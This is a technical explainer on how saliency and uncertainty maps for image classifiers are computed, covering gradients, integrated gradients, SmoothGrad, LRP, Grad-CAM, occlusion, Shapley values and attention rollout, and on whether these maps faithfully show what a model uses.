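# Saliency maps and uncertainty maps for image classifiers: how they work and whether they show what a model uses

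## What the two kinds of map show, and what it means for a classifier to use a feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "fireboat" or "malignant tumour". A saliency map is a second picture, the same shape as the original, whose colours mark how important each pixel supposedly was to one such answer. An uncertainty map looks similar, but its colours show either how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's uncertainty or how uncertain the explanation itself is. People want these maps because modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can understand one by reading its millions of adjustable numbers (weights).

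*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes an early and influential version, with saliency maps computed for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Dozens of methods have followed, and they don't agree very well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but some arises because "important" has several meanings and different methods measure different ones.

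### The classifier as a function

A computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods usually work on the score, since the probability of "dog" can go up just because the score for "cat" went down.

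The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number moved a tiny amount and the others stayed the same. Software computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. This takes little computation, which is why so many methods start from gradients.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and records where each filter responds. It then sets negative responses to zero, often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and repeats the process, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others. People display these attention weights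 as saliency maps, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cautions that raw attention gives only a partial view of how information flows through the network.

### Saliency maps and baselines

An attribution is the number a method gives to an input feature, here a pixel or a patch, to represent its share in the output or its influence on it. A saliency map arranges these attributions in the shape of the image. In the usual colouring, described by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, red marks features that raise the class score and blue marks features that lower it.

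Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For object recognition they recommend a black image, on which the network's output is close to neutral. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. None of these inputs is truly free of features. Black pixels, for example, may be evidence in an X-ray or a photograph of a black cat.

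### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty map

Uncertainty attribution is the method most similar to saliency mapping. It calculates how much each pixel contributed to a measure of the classifier's predictive uncertainty, rather than to the class score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary saliency maps are a poor substitute because they depend on the predicted class, and so often fail to explain images that the model misclassified with high uncertainty. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, draw separate maps for missing evidence and for evidence that supports several classes at once.

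Explanation uncertainty is uncertainty in the saliency map itself. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, treat the network's weights as a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of values. Each draw of weights gives a slightly different saliency map, and the spread of values at each pixel measures how uncertain its attribution is. When a pixel has a high attribution but a wide spread, its brightness on any single map is not very reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that anyone who relies on explanations in driving or medicine should measure this spread too.

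The remaining kind comes from segmentation, where a model labels every pixel (as "road" or "pavement", for example) and so has a separate uncertainty value for each one. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. In a street scene from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), aleatoric uncertainty is high along the edge between pavement and road, where human annotators tend to make mistakes, and epistemic uncertainty is high on a stretch of pavement unlike any in the training images. Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, use "uncertainty map" in this sense for prostate scans.

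A segmentation uncertainty map shows how uncertain a model is about each pixel's label, while an uncertainty attribution map shows which pixels make it uncertain about the label of the whole image. For example, a smudge in the corner of an X-ray could make a diagnosis uncertain even though the smudge itself doesn't need a label.

The shared name causes confusion. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (Kose, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) introduces uncertainty maps for deepfake detectors on the grounds that saliency maps don't show how certain a pixel's contribution is, which is a matter of explanation uncertainty. But the maps it computes show uncertainty attribution, the gradient of the detector's predictive uncertainty with respect to each pixel. A reader who relies on the stated motivation will think a bright cheek means the attribution there is uncertain, when it means only that small changes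 there would alter the detector's uncertainty.

### Nudge, removal, share

"The model uses this feature" can mean at least three things:

- **Nudge:** the output changes if the feature changes slightly.
- **Removal:** the output changes if a baseline value replaces the feature.
- **Share:** the feature receives part of the output when a method divides the output among all the features.

For a linear model, the answers to the three questions are easy to reconcile. Let the model be f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with baseline values b₁ and b₂. Nudging x₁ by d changes the output by w₁d, so the effect per unit of nudge is w₁. Replacing x₁ with its baseline lowers the output by w₁(x₁ − b₁). The gap between the output at the input and the output at the baseline is w₁(x₁ − b₁) + w₂(x₂ − b₂), so each feature's share of the gap equals its removal effect. Given a baseline, the weights are enough to answer all three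 questions for any input.

The answers can still rank the features in opposite order. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar adds $10 to the final capital if it goes into x₂ and only $1.05 if it goes into x₁, but x₁ accounts for $105,000 of that capital and x₂ for only $10,000. With two investments, it is obvious that "where should the next dollar go?" and "where did the money come from?" are different questions. When a map colours a photograph of a dog, it is much less obvious whether the colours show the effect of changing each pixel or how much each pixel contributed to the output.

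A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximate the network near the image with a linear model, whose weights are the gradient. The gradient is a sound measure of how a small change to a pixel affects the output, but it can be badly wrong about the effect of removing the pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so judged by small changes, the function doesn't use x. Yet setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

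With two variables, the three readings can all differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The output is 1.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input (nudge) | 1 | 0 |
| Drop when the baseline replaces this feature alone (removal) | 1 | 1 |
| Share under integrated gradients, which adds up slopes on the straight path from baseline to input | 1 | 0 |
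| Share under Shapley–Shubik, which averages over every order of switching the features on | ½ | ½ |

A small change to x₂ doesn't affect the output, because x₁ is the smaller number. Removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effects add up to 2, twice the actual output. Both ways of sharing the output between the inputs satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, but they still disagree. Even Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

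This also happens outside toy functions. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for five widely used methods, the attributions of every group of pixels add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five methods give the same map. Otherwise, one number per pixel can't capture how pixels work together. They illustrated this with a handwritten-digit classifier and an image of a zero. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, while a method that blanks out one pixel at a time did not. When the team deleted pixels in order of each map's attributions, the one-at-a-time ranking had the greater effect at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking did. This is probably because the middle matters a lot as a whole, even though no single pixel in it matters much.

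Nudging pixels and removing them can also give different results on real photographs. In one image from *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the gradients of a large object-recognition network were high to the left of a camera and above it. The paper blanked out those regions and concluded that the gradients were a poor measure of importance for that image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already tested importance by covering portions of an image, but removal is ambiguous too. Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the covering patch changes the map, and in their example only large patches brought out the main subject.

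Uncertainty maps have the same ambiguity. Kose and colleagues' maps are the nudge type, while Wang and colleagues require shares that add up to the total uncertainty.

Even a linear model can use a feature that carries no information about the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes data in which x₁ equals the target y minus unrelated noise x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, with both weights equal to 1, because adding x₂ cancels the noise and recovers y exactly. This model uses x₂ on all three readings. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting or weather could play this role in photographs. A person who sees the background highlighted on a saliency map may conclude that the classifier treats sunshine as evidence of a dog, when it is only correcting for the sunshine. Inspecting the weights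 can't reveal which of these the classifier is doing, because the difference lies in the data.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language models, separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's answer. For a saliency map, this means how well the map reflects what the output depends on. Since "depends on" has the several senses above, a map can accurately show how the output responds to small changes in the input but not how it responds when parts of the input are removed.

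A map that highlights the object is plausible, but that is weak evidence that it is faithful, because anything that traces edges will produce a recognisable object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran an edge detector on photographs and produced pictures strikingly similar to the output of some saliency methods. The edge detector has no access to the classifier or its training data, so its pictures cannot explain either. In medical images, Poolpol and colleagues note, a map may overlap with a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing. Most of the class-specific methods they tried on a breast MRI classifier did find the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods differed substantially in how much removing the highlighted patches affected the classifier's confidence.

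A faithful map can also look absurd. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the mark. Milder cases are harder to judge. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf underneath. The leaf may help the network classify the image, in which case a map that left it out would be less faithful, or the method may be at fault. We can't tell which by looking at the picture, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the method.

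Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They don't accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness either. A system could highlight random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make fewer mistakes, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness can't be achieved, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or set of inputs.

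What a person needs from a map depends on their purpose. Haufe and colleagues compare a developer who wants to prune inputs that a model ignores, a physician who wants to rule out reliance on features with no biological relevance, and a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. The developer needs to find every feature the model depends on, including suppressors. The regulator needs to know more than whether the model depends on a protected attribute, because a model may use the attribute to cancel its influence. Haufe and colleagues hold that no single explanation can serve all three people. It is therefore more useful to ask for which purposes, if any, a person can trust a saliency or uncertainty map than to ask whether such maps work in general.

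## How saliency maps are computed

How a saliency map is computed determines what its numbers measure, and therefore which purposes it suits. Every method in this section takes a trained classifier and one image, and works without changing the classifier's weights. Some methods work backwards through the network from a class score to the pixels, which requires access to the network's internals. Others run the network on many altered copies of the image, which is slower but requires only the output. In the formulas below, S(x) is the score of the class in question for image x, and xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image.

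### Gradients

The simplest map is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ for every i. A colour image has three slopes per pixel (red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three. They use absolute values to find the pixels where the smallest change moves the score the most. As a result, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score.

Gradient maps of real photographs tend to look noisy. Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, was first used to sharpen them, but Ancona and colleagues give a better reason for multiplying by the input. In a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is exactly what it adds to the output, so the product measures the feature's share of the output rather than the effect of a small change in the feature.

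Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can turn a sharp edge in the photograph into an edge in the map, even when the gradient has none there. The multiplication also gives every pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0. If 0 means black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. In practice, 0 often represents a different colour. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the standard preparation for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This preparation subtracts the collection's average colour, a dull grey, from every pixel, so pixels of that grey vanish from the map.

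Gradient times input satisfies completeness for linear models and for some nonlinear networks. Most convolutional networks use a ReLU, the function max(0, z), to set negative responses to zero. If such a network adds no constants (biases) to its sums, doubling the image doubles the score, and the products sum exactly to the score. Sarpong and Commey's statement that completeness holds only for linear models is therefore slightly too strict. Real networks usually have biases, however, so in practice the products don't sum exactly to the score.

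### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both methods can miss a feature entirely. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from the previous section rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope at x = 2 is 0. The gradient and gradient times input (2 × 0) therefore both give its only input an attribution of 0. This is called gradient saturation, and it can also happen with a class score when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for the class.

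Integrated gradients gets round the flat spot by measuring slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. The integral is the average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from baseline to image. For the saturated function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

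The features' attributions add up to the total change in score, however many features there are. This property is called completeness. At each small step along the path, the score changes by the sum of every feature's slope times its movement. Adding up one feature's terms over all the steps gives its attribution, so the attributions together equal the whole change in score.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and each point needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in score, and to use more points if they don't. This check tests only how accurately the sum approximates the integral. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau,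 Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that completeness, the property being checked, can even make it harder to predict how a model responds to changes.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues want it to have a score near zero and to contain no signal of its own. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the map for an image of an elephant would contain traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, but Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it may give cleaner edges.

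But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) causes the black ball problem again, because it is zero wherever a pixel matches the baseline. Any baseline of a single colour therefore hides the pixels of that colour, as a black baseline hides black pixels. One remedy is to draw many baselines at random from the training images and average the results, a method called expected gradients or GradientSHAP. Another, blur integrated gradients, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step.

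Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline can matter, using f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 when the baseline is (1, 0). The model and its output are the same in both cases, but x₁ doesn't change between (1, 0) and the input, so it can't account for any of the change in output.

Every smooth path from baseline to image gives a complete set of attributions, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. One axiom, symmetry, requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.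 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These theorems don't guarantee that images along the straight path resemble the photographs the network was trained on. From a black baseline, the path passes through very dark copies of the image, and the network may have had little training on photographs that dark. Guided integrated gradients bends the path according to the gradients along it, and loses symmetry as a result.

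### Averaging over noise

Smilkov and colleagues looked for the source of the static in gradient maps. They took an image, changed it along a line so short that a person couldn't see any difference, and plotted the slopes for one pixel. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the slopes swung sharply. A slope at a single point therefore reveals little about even the closest neighbours of the image. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradient maps:

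SG(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the image's range of values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged both by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. These settings therefore produce maps that look clean and plausible, but may not be more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the speckles might accurately describe what the network does.

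Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad, if the gradients keep their signs, is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The smoothed model's score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad is therefore faithful to the smoothed model, and how far that model differs from the original depends on the amount of noise. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, as many do, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

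Noise can also push a pixel outside the valid range, making it brighter than white or darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of leftover speckle in almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts their share at up to 12.62%.

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but computes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. A pixel is bright on a VarGrad map if its gradient varies a lot across the copies, even if those gradients average to zero.

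### Changing the rules of the backward pass

At each ReLU, an ordinary backward pass lets the signal from the layer above through only if the neuron's input was positive when the network classified the image. Deconvolution, an older visualisation technique, ignores the neuron's input and blocks any negative signal. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both rules.

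| Neuron's input | Signal from above | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation was designed to produce sharp pictures of the patterns that excite neurons in the higher layers. It discards negative signals, which mark neurons that work against the one under study, so that only supporting evidence remains. The pictures are sharp, but *Striving for Simplicity* states that they are not true gradients. They also don't measure the effect of nudging or removing part of the input, or that part's share of the output. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show one photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for both classes. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change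 when random numbers replace the network's weights.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a kind of bookkeeping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score, call it the relevance of the output neuron, and hand it down layer by layer so that every layer's total stays the same. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron k with weight wᵢₖ, it receives

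Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its activation. Suppose a neuron has relevance 3 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1. The inputs receive relevance 4 and −1, so the one that lowered the neuron's activation gets negative relevance.

Keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which preserves the total but counts every pixel as evidence for the prediction. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and the user has to pick one. The proportional rule fails when contributions cancel and its denominator approaches zero, so the ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator. Other rules weight positive and negative contributions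 differently. People often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the ε-rule to a tissue classifier's final layer and the αβ-rule to its convolutional layers.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input when a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and ε is negligible. The map can then be computed by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends this method because it involves no division and needs no ε. With some other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, the ε-rule can give a few pixels enormous values, and Ancona and colleagues found that it failed to produce meaningful maps.

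DeepLIFT works in a similar way but compares every neuron's activation with its activation at a baseline. At each nonlinearity f, it uses the average slope between the neuron's two inputs, (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z is the input for the image and z̄ the input for the baseline. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's attributions are very close to those of integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply features together, and take far less computation.

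Sundararajan and colleagues object to both LRP and DeepLIFT because the answer can depend on how someone builds the network. They compare two small networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both. DeepLIFT assigns (1.5, −0.5) in the network where the subtraction of 1 comes later, and (2, −1) in the other. This difference is a defect for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, but it might not bother someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its output.

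### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues chose it because its patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects and its grids still preserve location. Saliency maps computed from earlier layers are worse at separating one class from another.

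If Aᵏ is feature map k, with Z cells, its weight for the class is the average slope over the cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose that for the class "cat" a feature map for pointed ears has weight 2 and one for wheels has weight −1. A cell with an ear response of 3 and a wheel response of 1 scores 5. A cell with an ear response of 0 and a wheel response of 4 scores −4. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so its maps never show evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because cells with negative scores probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

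Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping, which requires a particular kind of final layer. Networks without that layer have to be modified and retrained, which raised the classification error of one well-known network by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients in place of the final layer's weights. In effect, it treats everything after the chosen layer as linear, so the approximation can be poor if that part of the network saturates.

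The map is much coarser than it looks. The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and it is 7 by 7 in many current networks. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, typically by blending neighbouring cells. This blending creates the smooth outline that seems to follow a dog's back, since the method computed only 49 numbers. Each cell also depends on pixels outside the square it covers, because each layer of the network mixes in information from the surroundings.

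Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The result can show the stripes of a tiger cat, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which would produce much the same ones for a network with random weights.

### Altering the image

In occlusion, the user covers part of the image with a grey or black patch, runs the classifier again, records the drop in the score, and moves the patch along. It uses no gradients, and it is the easiest of these methods to interpret because each number is a measured drop in the score. Covering an image of 224 by 224 pixels with side-by-side patches of 16 by 16 takes 196 runs, whereas covering one pixel at a time takes 50,176. The patch's size and colour both affect the map, the colour because it acts as the baseline. The score may also drop only because the network was never trained on photographs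 with grey squares in them.

RISE covers many places at once. It generates thousands of random masks, each hiding some parts of the image and leaving others visible, and records the score for each masked copy. With N masks Mₙ, which have the value 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it isn't, the attribution of pixel i is

RISEᵢ = Σₙ S(x ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙᵢ / (N × E[M])

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average mask value. This is simply the average score over the masks that leave pixel i visible. It is not a difference, so even a pixel that the classifier ignores gets a positive number, namely the average score over all masks. Only the contrast between pixels means anything.

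LIME approximates the classifier with a linear model. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, creates copies with random patches altered, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits the linear model to predict the classifier's score from which patches are unaltered, and uses the model's weights as the attributions. The user chooses how to divide the image, what to replace the missing patches with, and how much to favour copies close to the original. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that if all the copies fall where the score is flat, LIME will miss a feature the classifier uses, just as a gradient does.

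Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine the features arriving one by one in random order, each adding something to the score on arrival. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. If there are d features and v(T) is the score when only the features in group T are present, then

φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! × (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

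where the sum runs over every group T that doesn't contain i, and |T| is the number of features in the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of T arrive before i. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division satisfies completeness together with three further conditions: interchangeable features get equal amounts, features that never change the score get zero, and attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each.

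Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every possible group of features, and d features form 2^d groups. Twenty features take about a million runs of the model, and the 196 patches from the occlusion example would take about 10^59, so software estimates the values from a sample of groups. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a linear model to randomly masked copies of the input, much as LIME does, but it weights the copies so that fitting to every possible mask would give the exact Shapley values.

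The theorem doesn't specify what v(T) should be, and Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most consequential choice. One option is to fill in absent features from a baseline. The other is to take the average score over images that agree with x on the features in T. The two coincide only if features are independent of each other, and neighbouring pixels rarely are. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour filling in, arguing that averaging confuses correlation with causation, so a feature can get credit merely for accompanying one that matters. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that filling in tests the model on combinations of features that never occur. I doubt either objection will go away for photographs, because half a dog on a black background is a strange picture, and the average over all photographs that contain the same half of a dog is hard to compute.

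### The maximum of two numbers

To compare these methods, suppose a classifier scores "dog" by either the face or the tail, whichever provides stronger evidence. Its output is f = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the evidence from the face and x₂ is the evidence from the tail. The input is (3, 2), so the output is 3, and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Method | x₁ (face) | x₂ (tail) | What the number measures |
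|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | Effect of a tiny increase, per unit |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | The same, averaged over noisy copies |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | Drop when this feature alone goes missing |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | Share of the output as both features grow together |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | Average amount added over all orders of arrival |
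| RISE, each feature visible half the time | 3 | 2.5 | Average output when this feature is visible |

The tail's gradient is 0 because only the larger number counts, so making the tail slightly stronger has no effect. SmoothGrad gives the tail a value of 0.24 because noise makes it the larger of the two in 24% of copies. VarGrad would give both features the same value, about 0.18, because whenever one slope changes from 0 to 1, the other changes from 1 to 0.

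Covering the face only reduces the output from 3 to 2, because the tail still produces an output of 2, and covering the tail doesn't change the output. The occlusion attributions are therefore 1 for the face and 0 for the tail, which together account for only a third of the original output.

Integrated gradients follows the points (3α, 2α). The face value is larger than the tail value along this path, so the output's slope is always 1 with respect to the face and 0 with respect to the tail. Multiplying these slopes by the distances 3 and 2 gives attributions of 3 for the face and 0 for the tail. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If the face is added first, it contributes 3 and the tail contributes 0. If the tail is added first, it contributes 2 and the face contributes 1. The averages are 2 for the face and 1 for the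 tail.

All of these rows are correct. The Shapley calculation, unlike integrated gradients, shows that the tail is worth 2 by itself, which matters to someone asking whether the classifier could work without the face. The gradient is the right method for finding which small change would raise the score. Methods can also disagree because of errors, such as using too few steps for integrated gradients or too few samples for Shapley values. Users can detect these errors by increasing the number of steps or samples and checking whether the results change.

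### Methods for transformers

Most of the methods above also run on vision transformers, with adjustments. Grad-CAM needs a grid, so users arrange each patch's list of numbers by the patch's original position in the image. The usual choice of layer, the last one, is a problem in the original vision transformer. That model adds an extra item, called the class token, to the list of patches and computes the class scores from that token alone. After the last layer, the other patches have no influence on the score, so their gradients are zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore apply Grad-CAM at the input to the last block of layers. In their benchmark, rankings of methods on convolutional networks carried over only weakly to transformers.

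Attention rollout uses the attention weights themselves. Let A_L be the table of weights in layer L, averaged over the several attention mechanisms (heads) that work in parallel there. Row i lists how much item i draws on each of the others. Every layer also adds its input to its output, so each item keeps part of itself, and rollout represents this by mixing in the identity matrix I:

R_L = ½ × (A_L + I) × R_(L−1), starting from R₀ = I

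The row for the class token in the final table is the saliency map. Multiplying the tables accounts for information that travels in stages. Suppose that in layer 1 patch A draws entirely on patch B, while B and the class token draw only on themselves. In layer 2 the class token draws entirely on patch A. The attention weights of layer 2 alone would attribute everything to A. Rollout leaves ½ with the class token and gives ¼ each to A and B, because half of what A passed on had come from B.

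Rollout needs only one forward pass. However, its formula doesn't include the class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". Attention weights are also never negative, so the map can't show evidence against a class. The formula also leaves out what the network does with information after attention has moved it.

AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to attention and starts from a particular class score. The older rules have difficulty with attention because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the weights and the contents they combine (called values). AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. The weights' relevance then passes back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to one. AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a linear function for this step. If item j has raw score Zⱼ, weight Aⱼ and relevance Rⱼ,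 the raw score receives Zⱼ × (Rⱼ − Aⱼ × ΣₖRₖ). An item's raw score thus gains relevance only to the extent that the item has more than its share of the total relevance, in proportion to its weight. AttnLRP uses the ε-rule for linear layers.

Rollout and AttnLRP both depend on details of the network's design. Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked seven transformer variants but could apply them to only one, the plain vision transformer. The other six have no class token and use forms of attention that the available AttnLRP software has no rules for.

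### Costs, requirements and colours

The table counts a run as one pass through the network, forwards or forwards and back.

| Method | What the network must provide | Runs per map | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Slopes | 1 | How to combine colours |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes | 20 to 300 | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Slopes | About 50 | Amount of noise |
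| Guided backpropagation | ReLUs | 1 | How to combine colours |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | A rule for every type of layer | 1 or 2 | Rules, and for DeepLIFT a baseline |
| Grad-CAM | A layer arranged as a grid | 1, with only part of the way back | Layer |
| Occlusion | Output only | One per patch position | Size and colour of the patch |
| RISE | Output only | Thousands | Number and size of masks |
| LIME, sampled Shapley values | Output only | One per altered copy | Patches, replacement for missing ones, number of copies |
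| Attention rollout | Attention weights and a class token | 1, forwards only | How to combine heads |
| AttnLRP | Standard attention | 1 | Rules |

The last step is to turn the numbers into colours, either keeping their signs or taking absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that keeping the signs helps for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but that absolute values give clearer pictures for photographs. Their explanation is that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have slopes of opposite sign, although both are balls. Ancona and colleagues also found that, on a large classifier of photographs, the signs from all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor predictors of whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

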